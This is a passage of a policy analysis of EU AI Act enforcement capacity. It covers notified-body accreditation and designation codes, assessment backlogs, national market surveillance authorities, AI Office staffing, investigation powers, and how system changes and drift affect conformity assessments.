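Most applicants outside the medical field will probably prove their competence with an accreditation certificate. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, picks one standard for each assessment procedure so that certificates are comparable across countries. For Annex VII assessments, EA (2026) chose EN ISO/IEC 17065, which is for organisations that certify products. EA treats the Annex VII procedure as equivalent to Module H1, in which a notified body audits the whole quality system and examines the design.

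The Dutch rules illustrate what accreditation involves. RvA's *Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), a specification from the Dutch accreditation council, requires the applicant to be a legal person, which excludes sole traders and ordinary partnerships. The council checks the relevant law's additional requirements at the first assessment, and rechecks those that the accreditation standard does not cover at least once in each accreditation cycle. A notified body must also be able to judge a product directly against the law when the manufacturer has not used harmonised standards, which is currently the normal case for AI.

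These checks may be too light on testing. EA's *Non-aligned legislations/modules/activities* (2026), which is mandatory from June, lists extra abilities that accreditors must check for each procedure. For Annex VII, they must check that the body can decide whether a system meets the requirements and can audit a quality system. For product examinations under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, they must check decision-making, product knowledge and testing. It is hard to see why assessing emotion-recognition software should require less product knowledge than assessing a router.

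EA has a partial answer, because EN ISO/IEC 17065 already requires a body that carries out tests to follow the relevant parts of the standard for laboratories, and it includes a general requirement of competence. But EA lists the extra clauses to show accreditors what to check, and without them some accreditors may check more thoroughly than others. Accreditors have until June 2027 to apply the rule.

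An accredited company can issue certificates under the Act only after the notifying authority has notified it through the Commission's electronic system. The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database, NANDO. Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024) reproduces the original rule, under which the notification describes the body's assessment activities, the types of AI system and the evidence of competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if the authority relied on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the body before deciding whether the designation is justified.

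### What a designation covers

A notified body may assess only the types of system for which it holds a designation. In Annex XIV, which they added through the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU set out 22 codes for describing those types:

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products, with one code for each of the eleven product laws left in Section A of Annex I |
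| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0204 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
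| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

Applicants combine AIP and AIB codes, which describe what a system is for, with AIH codes, which describe how it works. Suppose a company that certifies medical devices wants to assess an app that looks for melanoma in photographs, a heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms and a program that drafts diagnoses with a large language model. It needs AIP 0111 because all three are medical devices, AIH 0204 for the photographs, AIH 0202 for the heart signal and AIH 0301 for the language model. If it later wants to assess software that detects emotions in a voice, it will already have the code for audio but will have to add AIB 0203.

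The technology codes are rather uneven, with five for conventional machine learning and only one for all of generative AI. AIH 0401 is odder still because it covers technologies that have not yet emerged, and a company can hardly prove today that it understands them. It also overlaps with AIH 0301, since an agent built on a language model could fall under AIH 0301 because of the model or under AIH 0401 because it is an agent. A careful applicant will ask for both. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

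### How many there are

No company held a designation under the Act in early 2026. In March, DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification group, announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council for the same three types of system.

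Neither announcement mentions notification, so the two accreditations do not show that any body has been notified under the Act. The companies' marketing could lead a hurried reader to count them as notified bodies. DEKRA describes itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "Accredited CE certification". Both accreditations also predate Annex XIV. They correspond to the three AIB codes, but the announcements do not specify which technologies the companies can assess, and a notification must now do so.

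The Dutch case suggests that accreditation need not take years. In September 2025 the council did not list the AI Act among the laws for which it offered accreditation, and six months later it had accredited DEKRA. But DEKRA and BSI are large companies with long experience of certification, so a newcomer might well take longer. Neither company's announcement covers AI in products such as medical devices, lifts or toys, for which product law may require an outside assessor.

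### How missing standards create demand

Most Annex III providers will never need a notified body. In seven of the annex's eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit, providers use internal control whether or not standards exist. A shortage of assessors therefore cannot delay hiring software, for example, and is a poor reason for having postponed the rules in those seven areas, though the lack of standards may be a better one.

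The remaining area is biometrics, which excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, which narrows the area further. A public authority, rather than a private notified body, assesses systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. That leaves the private bodies with systems for other customers, such as shops and stadiums.

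How many of these providers need a notified body depends partly on standards, because a biometric provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Similarly, makers of certain toys and boats that contain high-risk AI can use the self-assessment route only if the standards or specifications they have applied cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, so a gap on one requirement, such as accuracy, rules it out. By late October 2026, the Commission had not cited a standard for any of those requirements, so nobody could have used this route.

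The lack of standards gives the same few specialists more applications to assess, and each assessment takes longer because the assessor has more to work out alone.

A company seeking designation would have to hire specialists and prepare for accreditation now, while the lack of standards guarantees it customers. Once standards are available, biometric providers can assess themselves, and many of those customers may disappear. A cautious company might reasonably decide not to apply, particularly if it has no medical-device business to fall back on.

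### How a queue forms

Suppose *λ* providers apply over a year, and *n* notified bodies can each complete *c* assessments in that time. If applications exceed capacity, *λ* − *nc* of them are unfinished at the end of the year. A provider that applies then must wait

(*λ* − *nc*) / *nc* years

before anyone starts on its system. In the following example, all the inputs are assumed. There are three bodies, and each can complete 20 assessments a year if standards exist. In that case 50 providers apply, because the others assess themselves. Without standards, 150 apply. The last column adds the assumption that each assessment takes half as long again when there is no standard to work from.

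| | Standards exist | No standards | No standards, slower assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications in the year | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Assessments completed | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Unfinished at the end of the year | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| Wait for a new applicant | None | 18 months | 33 months |

Doubling the number of bodies would cut the longest wait from 33 months to about 10.5. Finishing the standards would eliminate the wait, at least with these numbers.

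Even when yearly capacity is sufficient, a queue can form if providers all apply at once. If all 50 providers in the first column applied three months before the deadline, the bodies would complete 15 assessments in time. The other 35 would take another seven months, and the providers could not lawfully sell those systems while they waited.

The calculation also assumes, too optimistically, that any notified body can take any application. A toy robot that uses a camera to keep away from a child's face would need an assessor competent in both toys and image recognition. Spare capacity at a body designated only for biometrics would not help the robot's manufacturer.

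### The warning from medical devices

The certifiers of medical devices have faced a similar problem before. Their association, Team-NB, says in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that it aims to promote high standards of assessment and consistent application of the EU's rules on medical devices. In October 2025 it told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). It expected weaker enforcement and delayed product launches.

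Team-NB argued that if the rules are unclear, developers submit incomplete files, and the notified body has to ask for more information and review them again. One unclear requirement can therefore use up assessors' time on dozens of applications. Team-NB also worried that overly detailed rules on specialists' qualifications could raise the cost of hiring them. It asked the Commission to build on the existing arrangements for appointing medical-device bodies and to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs.

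Team-NB's members have an obvious interest in easier designation and in compensation. They also have a less obvious opposing interest, because a body designated early gains from a shortage of competitors. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes companies from both the BSI and DEKRA groups. These interests do not make the warning wrong. Notified bodies know better than anyone how long their work takes, but their view of how much checking they need deserves less weight.

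Experience with the Medical Device Regulation gives the warning some support. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017 and, after a delay during the pandemic, began applying it in May 2021. It was stricter than the old rules, and existing certifiers needed a new designation. In January 2023 the Commission reported that 36 bodies had one. By then manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, and getting a certificate commonly took more than a year. Many older certificates were due to expire in May 2024, but in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

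The medical device rules made manufacturers replace thousands of certificates for products already on sale. The AI Act's main advantage is that it spares most systems already on the market, so the first systems awaiting assessment should be mainly new or redesigned. But the medical certifiers of 2017 had been assessing devices for decades and still could not keep up, and few assessors have comparable experience of AI.

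After negotiators agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB argued in a statement that designation could begin only after further legal acts at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about eighteen months before August 2028 for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. In Team-NB's view, a one-year extension did little to make up for the nearly two years that legislators had largely wasted.

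This timetable may be too pessimistic for biometrics, since the Dutch council accredited DEKRA and BSI without waiting for the Omnibus, and the codes have been in force since July. It is more plausible for medical devices. As EA points out, medical-device bodies do not prove their competence through accreditation, so they cannot take the same route. Public authorities have to examine them, and some may still be waiting for a national law that gives them the task.

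### What the 2026 changes add

Parliament and the Council responded mainly by simplifying designation. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through a unified assessment. A body already designated under a product law can use the same procedure, and one AI Act designation then covers every Section A law under which it is designated. A company that certifies lifts, boats and protective equipment would otherwise have had to apply three times.

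The single application, however, is available only where the product law provides for one. In recital 17, the European Parliament and the Council give the medical-device regulations as examples, but only "where such an application and procedure is established" under them. Other applicants can still reuse documents from their existing designations, which helps a little.

The Omnibus also reduces the problem of missing authorities. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, the authority that designates bodies under a product law now also handles the unified procedure for the AI Act. A country that has not named an authority for the AI Act can therefore still process an application from a medical-device certifier. But officials whose experience is in medical devices will have to judge whether the applicant understands machine learning.

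Bodies already notified under a product law can also assess the AI in the products that law covers for an interim period. The original Act gave them this power with no end date, so the Omnibus in effect made it temporary and added a duty to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The power applies only to bodies whose existing notification included a check of their independence and competence under four paragraphs of Article 31. One of these paragraphs requires staff who know the relevant types of AI. A lift inspection company that its authority last examined in 2019 probably has no evidence that it was checked for this.

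The power may expire before bodies need it. In recital 18, Parliament and the Council describe it as lasting for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applied in time could arguably keep using the power while it waited for a decision. That is the better reading, since the article is binding and the recital is not. But the article contains no rule for a body whose application fails, or whose authority takes a year to decide. If a body applies on the last day, its authority will have barely six months to decide before manufacturers need their certificates.

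These changes mostly speed up paperwork, which has some value because the people who fill in the forms are often the same experts who assess products. But filing one application instead of two does not give a company anyone who can examine a training dataset. The codes come closest to addressing expertise, because applicants must use them to specify the technologies they claim to understand. This can reveal a shortage of specialists, but it does not increase their number.

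More bodies would qualify if the authorities asked for less, and Team-NB's concern about detailed qualification requirements suggests relaxing them. Some requirements, such as a particular degree, may well be pointless. But relaxing the substantive ones would shorten the queue while making certificates less informative. In the medical field, it would be safer to let experienced device certifiers work with outside AI specialists, which the Act's subcontracting rules allow, provided that the certifier keeps enough knowledge to check their work.

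Certifiers preparing for the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act will soon compete for the same specialists, because both groups need people who can test software for security. The Cyber Resilience Act requires member states to "strive to ensure" that there are enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, in a provision reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*. The AI Act sets no such target. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for biometric systems.

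## Whether public authorities have the staff, skills and access to audit systems

Providers assess nearly all the systems in Annex III themselves, including hiring software, so having more notified bodies would not help someone whom that software has wrongly rejected. The first outsider to examine the software will probably be a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems already on the market. A notified body sees a system because the provider needs a certificate, but an authority has to find out that something may be wrong, get the evidence and work out what it means.

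When a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority also acts as the notified body. Under Article 74(8), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, that authority must be the national data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. It might later have to investigate a system it had approved, and may be slow to conclude that its approval was wrong.

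When the police develop their own facial recognition system, its technical documentation stays on police premises, and only authority staff with the right security clearance may see it. A country therefore needs people who understand facial recognition and can also pass vetting, which makes it harder to bring in university experts for short periods.

### Which countries have named an authority

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced that the AI Office and national authorities had started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Some countries may have had no national authority to enforce it.

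Each member state must choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed one for eight of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The national decisions were not yet final in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain.

The Commission's list only partly matched the nine countries that, by artificialintelligenceact.eu's count in June, had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. It omitted four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) and included Latvia, for which the website's only evidence was a ministry report suggesting who should do the work. The two sources count slightly different things, and the Commission may have been slow to update its page.

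Sources conflict on whether Denmark has appointed its supervisors. A law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration as market surveillance authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published four days after enforcement began, reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. Both could be true if the 2025 law covers only part of the Act, but Danes would still have trouble finding out where to send a complaint.

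Some of the largest countries were late too. In June 2026, France and Germany had named their lead authorities only in draft laws. Poland's lower house had just voted to create a new commission for the purpose, but the upper house had not yet approved it. All three countries will probably have formally established their authorities by December 2027, when the rules for Annex III start, but an authority that gets its powers and budget in early 2027 will have less than a year to recruit specialists before then.

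### One regulator or fifteen

Governments have some freedom in how they organise supervision. By default, the authorities that already supervise a product also supervise the AI in it, and financial supervisors cover AI that banks use in their financial services. Beyond that, three models have emerged:

| Model | Example | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Central regulator | Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications, who is also the notifying authority |
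| Sector regulators | Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a new National AI Office to coordinate them |
| Data protection authority in the lead | Luxembourg (in a bill) | The National Commission for Data Protection |

When Ireland named its 15 bodies, the government said the country was among the few fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). Naming the bodies does not show that Ireland is ready, because they may have no staff who can examine a model. The tracker and the Commission's list both name the bodies but do not include staff numbers or budgets.

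Article 70(3) is much more demanding. National authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and with knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. If one person can master two of these seven fields, an authority needs at least four people to cover them all. Cyprus could in principle meet the requirement with one small team, while Ireland would need at least 60 people if each of its 15 bodies had to meet it alone.

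The wording could also be read as letting a country's authorities meet the requirement together, which would cost less. Ireland's National AI Office could then employ the machine-learning specialists and lend them to the other authorities. That seems the most sensible way to run a sectoral model, but the specialists would have to be available when a sector regulator needed them, and 15 regulators may well need them in the same month.

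Sector regulators have the advantage of knowing what a system is for. A medicines agency can judge how serious a missed diagnosis is, while a communications regulator would have to ask someone else. A data protection authority is used to investigating how companies treat people's data, which prepares it well for assessing hiring and credit software but poorly for assessing lifts. For Annex III alone, Luxembourg's model looks the strongest, because most of the harms there are unfair decisions about people.

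Hungary has made the unusual choice of appointing its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority. Article 70(1) requires authorities to act independently and impartially, and the conditions for supervising AI systems used in policing and migration are stricter. A government minister seems unlikely to meet those stricter conditions, so Hungary may need a different body for these systems.

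The Act requires member states to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, and to assess whether these are adequate, by 2 August 2025 and every two years afterwards. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations. The member states sit on the Board, so the governments that wrote the reports also review them, and Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. The next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules start, so a government that discovers a shortage then will have little time to fix it.

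### How an investigation would run

Suppose an applicant in her fifties complains that the software a supermarket chain uses never shortlists older people. The authority can go through up to six steps, and each calls for different people:

| Step | What the authority can do | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Open an evaluation if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk | Caseworkers who can recognise a pattern in complaints |
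| Documents | Demand full access to the provider's documentation | Lawyers and machine-learning engineers |
| Data | Examine the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate | Statisticians and secure computers |
| Tests | Run the system on its own cases | Test designers and people who know recruitment |
| Source code | See the code if two conditions are met | Software engineers and lawyers |
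| Orders | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | Engineers who can judge a remedy, and litigators |

The first step, finding which systems to investigate, may be the hardest. Anyone can complain, but a rejected applicant sees only her own result and can't tell whether her age was the reason. The authority will have better leads from December 2027, when certain deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the authority the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. Providers must also report serious incidents. The authority will need staff to read these assessments and reports.

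An authority can also investigate on its own initiative under the EU's general law on market surveillance. How often it does so affects how seriously providers take the rules. In a hypothetical country with 500 high-risk systems in use, if the authority picks ten at random each year, any one system has a 2% chance of being examined in a given year and about a 10% chance over five years. An authority that chooses its targets well will do better than that, but a provider that expects odds this low has little to fear from an audit, and in Burnat and Davidson's model such a provider makes less effort to prevent harm.

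Authorities have fairly broad access to documents and data. The provider must grant full access to both as far as the authority's task requires, and may have to provide it remotely. Market surveillance law also lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An authority could therefore subscribe to hiring software as an ordinary customer, submit a few thousand CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and see who gets an interview. The provider would not need to cooperate and would have no opportunity to prepare.

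The training data would show how past recruiters had treated older applicants. But the authority may request only what is strictly necessary, and it must protect the data and delete it when the work is over. If the data includes the CVs of half a million people, the authority needs security staff in place before its statisticians can start.

If the software runs on another company's general-purpose model, the provider may be unable to answer questions about that model. An authority that has tried everything else can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This power is useful, but the AI Office decides what is relevant without having seen the rest of the case.

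Under Article 74(13), an authority can get access to source code only as a last resort and must make a reasoned request. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and the authority must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, and most investigations can do without the code. However, an authority with nobody to run the tests will struggle to justify access.

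Even if an authority obtains the source code, it may learn little from it, because the program that runs a neural network can be short and ordinary, while the behaviour the authority wants to examine comes from the model's weights. Article 74(13) does not mention weights. An authority could argue that its general powers cover them, since market surveillance law gives access to a product's embedded software where necessary, but a well-advised provider would probably contest this.

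If the authority finds that the software breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets at most 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter period. That is enough time to change a threshold or switch off a feature, but rarely enough to collect better training data, retrain a model and test it again. In serious cases, the choice will therefore often be between a quick repair of doubtful value and taking the product off the market. A company facing withdrawal is likely to go to court, where the authority will have to defend its statistics under cross-examination.

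### Requests from equality bodies

A market surveillance authority also has to handle requests from bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. All 27 member states have named such bodies, with numbers ranging from one in Hungary to 20 in Germany. Under the original Act, these bodies could request a system's documentation directly. Since the Omnibus, they have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether fundamental rights law has been broken, the body can ask the authority to organise tests of the system.

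Providers benefit because they deal with one office instead of several, but an equality body with its own experts now depends on how busy another office is. In the six countries that had named no authority in June 2026, equality bodies had a right to request documents but no authority to send the requests to. Those gaps should close before the high-risk rules start. An understaffed authority would be a more lasting obstacle, because it could delay every other body's investigation as well as its own.

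### What European auditors have already done

Public bodies in Europe have audited algorithms for years without the AI Act. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2022 that six of the nine government algorithms it examined did not meet its basic requirements. Some of the nine were probably too simple to count as AI under the Act. The audit covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as limits on who could log in. As the state's auditor, the court had a legal right to the information, so it avoided the disputes over access that a private company might raise.

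In 2023 and 2024, the UK's data protection regulator audited developers of AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. The companies had agreed to the audits, but a company that wanted to hide problems might have refused.

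In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that scored its riders and allocated their work. Among other things, it found that the company had not ensured the algorithms' results were accurate and fair.

These cases are encouraging for the sort of authority that Luxembourg plans to put in charge, because in all three, auditors found serious problems by asking how an organisation had built, checked and used its system. They are less informative about harder cases, such as a system with good paperwork and a bias that appears only in thousands of test runs. A few selected audits also provide little evidence about whether an authority could do this work routinely.

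### What the AI Office has taken over

The Omnibus transfers responsibility for some of the most difficult systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. These now include ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

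There are exceptions for fields with their own supervisors. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems that the police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

Similar products can have different supervisors, depending on whether the same company built the product and the model it runs on. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a supermarket that used the agent. If a start-up built the same agent on the same model, the national authority would supervise both the start-up and the supermarket. This makes some sense because the AI Office already deals with OpenAI and knows its models. But a rejected applicant who wants to complain can hardly be expected to know who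 built the model.

A national authority that suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules can only ask the office to look into it. The request must set out the facts and well-founded reasons for suspicion, which already takes some investigation. The AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't, and the system can stay in use in the meantime.

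The AI Office has wider powers than national authorities in some respects. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. It can also accept binding commitments from companies and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. The Office can ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf and, if they agree, borrow their experts. This is sensible for a small office, but it will be drawing on the same limited supply of experts as the national authorities.

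The AI Office is also responsible for pre-sale assessment of the systems it supervises when they require a third-party check. Since AI in products is excluded, these will mostly be biometric systems, such as emotion-recognition software from a company that develops its own general-purpose model. The Commission had proposed to carry out these assessments itself, with the option of using notified bodies. Under the final text, it must entrust them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The AI Office will therefore not need a testing laboratory for this work, but it will have to wait, like others, for one of the few available assessors.

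Under the arrangement, the provider still pays the notified body but applies to the Commission, which presumably chooses the body and can withdraw the task at once if the work is inadequate. Unlike under the ordinary procedure, a notified body would then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. The arrangement would be worth trying for other providers too.

### How many people the AI Office has

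A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the safety team are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

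Those skills suit the safety team's main job of supervising the most capable models, but are less suited to finding out whether a recruitment agent treats older applicants fairly. That work is also likely to take priority. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and staff would be unlikely to put that aside for a complaint about shortlisting.

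The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had well over 100 responsibilities and, at the time, more than 125 staff. Two rounds of hiring had brought in 27 technology specialists. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox. By the summer of 2026, the figure was 38. Fortune (2026) described the expansion as under way, while Tech Policy Press called the 38 posts a proposal.

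Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain that at least 160 people should work on general-purpose models alone by 2030, more than the whole AI Office has now. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement of the rules on advanced AI, so it would probably want a large office, but even half the recommended number would be twice the present safety team.

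In recital 29, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU call for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, and the amended Article 64 provides for "adequate resources". Both are subject to the EU's budgetary procedure, so the money depends on negotiations that have little to do with AI.

### Sharing people and equipment

No country needs to build all this expertise alone. If an authority finds a fault that extends beyond its borders, it must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. One thorough investigation of hiring software in Dublin could therefore protect applicants in Lisbon. Authorities can also propose joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, of types of system that present a serious risk in two or more countries. Sharing work in this way is probably the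 most promising form of help, because it reduces the total work instead of shifting it to someone else.

National authorities can also ask for support from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects. The panel mainly advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Governments may have to pay for its help, and the Omnibus simplified the fees by setting them at the rate the Commission pays. An expert from the panel could design the test of the hiring software or explain an unusual result. The panel would be much less useful for routine cases, because its members cannot be full-time inspectors for 27 countries and the AI Office.

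Shared testing facilities would help authorities run tests that need expensive computing or specialised hardware. Article 84 provides for EU testing support structures, which can test systems for authorities and give them technical advice. The EU also co-funds facilities for testing AI in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing, although these mainly serve developers. Shared facilities would help less with hiring software, where the main difficulty is deciding what to test and judging the results, which takes people who know the local labour market and language.

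Regulatory sandboxes could give officials practice in examining AI systems. Officials can watch how a company's engineers choose data and fix errors, and ask questions that would be awkward in an investigation. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. But sandboxes take up staff time, and the companies that volunteer are probably not the ones inspectors most need to learn about.

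The AI Board can assess what training officials need and spread good practice, and it has a standing group for market surveillance authorities. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, member states exchanged experience on market surveillance and sandboxes. Such exchanges are useful and need few resources, but a country that has not yet hired any staff cannot send them to take part.

The AI Office may reclaim the full cost of its work on cases of non-compliance, and member states can give their own authorities the same right. An authority can recover this money only after it has found a breach, so it has to pay for staff up front. If ten investigations cost €100,000 each and four uncover breaches, the authority must first find €1 million and can later recover at most €400,000. It has to bear the other €600,000 itself, although confirming that six systems were sound is useful to the public. Fines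 do not fill the gap at EU level, because those that the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget.

### Starting with the documents

These worries may be exaggerated. A new authority can begin by asking providers for the technical documentation, risk assessments and test results that the Act requires them to have. A provider that cannot produce them has broken the rules, and a competent official can establish that without running the system. The Dutch and British audits suggest that this would uncover a good deal of non-compliance. For the few cases that need closer examination, the authority can hire a consultant or a university team, much as other market surveillance authorities send suspect toys to a laboratory.

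This is a sound plan for the first year or two. It focuses effort on the breaches that are easiest to prove and gives providers a reason to do the basic work. It also suits the current state of the standards, because an official can check that a provider measured its error rates even when nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate.

An authority that hires outside experts still needs some expertise of its own. A laboratory testing a toy knows which standard to apply and can report a pass or a fail, but a consultant testing recruitment software has to be told what would count as unfair. Someone at the authority also has to notice if the consultant's answer depends on a doubtful choice of metric. Article 70(3) requires authorities to have staff permanently available, and a country that relied entirely on contractors would have trouble showing that it complied.

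The documents also come from the provider. After the complaint about the supermarket's software, the authority might receive a complete file, including a bias test that the system passed because the provider compared applicants under 30 with those over 30 and never looked separately at people in their fifties. An official who checks only whether the test exists would close the case. To investigate further, the authority needs at least one person who would think to split the older group and has the data and time to do it.

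## Whether an assessment stays valid when a system changes

Even an honest and complete file describes a system only as it was when the provider assessed it. By the time an authority asks for the file, the system may behave differently. The provider may have retrained it on newer data, or it may have kept learning from its users. Many systems also run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update. And a system that nobody has modified can perform worse because its users or the people it judges have changed.

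### A tool that gets worse on its own

In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants who trained locally and 20% of those who trained abroad. When the provider assesses the tool, one in ten qualified applicants had trained abroad. Two years later, the employer recruits more widely, and the share is four in ten.

| | At assessment | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
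| Qualified applicants who trained abroad | 10% | 40% |
| Calculation | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 6.5% | 11% |

If the provider declared a maximum error rate of 8%, the tool now exceeds it, although neither its code nor its treatment of each group has changed.

Retraining could make this worse. If the provider retrains the tool only on the people it let through, those who trained abroad will make up 36% of the qualified people in the new data instead of 40%, because the tool has already removed a larger share of them. Each round of retraining can lower their share again, leaving the tool with less and less evidence about the group it handles worst.

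A change to one system can also cause problems in another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that uses linked systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and a monitor on the ward uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as foreseen in its assessment, and accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the second vendor validated its monitor on the old scores, so the monitor may now perform worse. Neither system has undergone a change that would clearly require a new assessment.

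### The test for a substantial modification

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the definition Osborne Clarke reproduces, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, made after the system is on the market or in use. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

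The drifting hiring tool does not meet this test, because a change in the applicants is not a change to the system. The provider must still correct the tool if it no longer complies, but the correction is a change to the system and may require a new assessment if the provider had not planned for it. This gives providers a mild incentive not to monitor closely for drift.

The word "affect" causes most of the difficulty. Read broadly, it covers almost any shift in accuracy; read narrowly, it covers only a change that might take the system below the required level. Recital 128 supports the broad reading, since it covers changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. The test in the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, is instead whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. That test is more workable for software that changes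 every month. When a new assessment is needed, the Blue Guide also lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests of anything the modification did not affect.

Schnurr applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. He thinks the first change below would probably meet the definition. He leaves the others open, so the answers given for them are what the definition seems to imply.

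| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, adding attendance data and video analysis | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear, because the purpose is wider but still recruitment |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Not if the assessment planned for this; otherwise it depends on the effect on accuracy and bias |
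| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Not if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Probably, if accuracy changes a lot and the vendor had not planned for it |

A retailer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties.

It is also unclear how the Act applies when a vendor tests an update on, say, 5% of real applicants, who receive real decisions from the new version. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research or as use of the modified system. The Act's exemption for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules on consent and registration.

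### Changes fixed in advance

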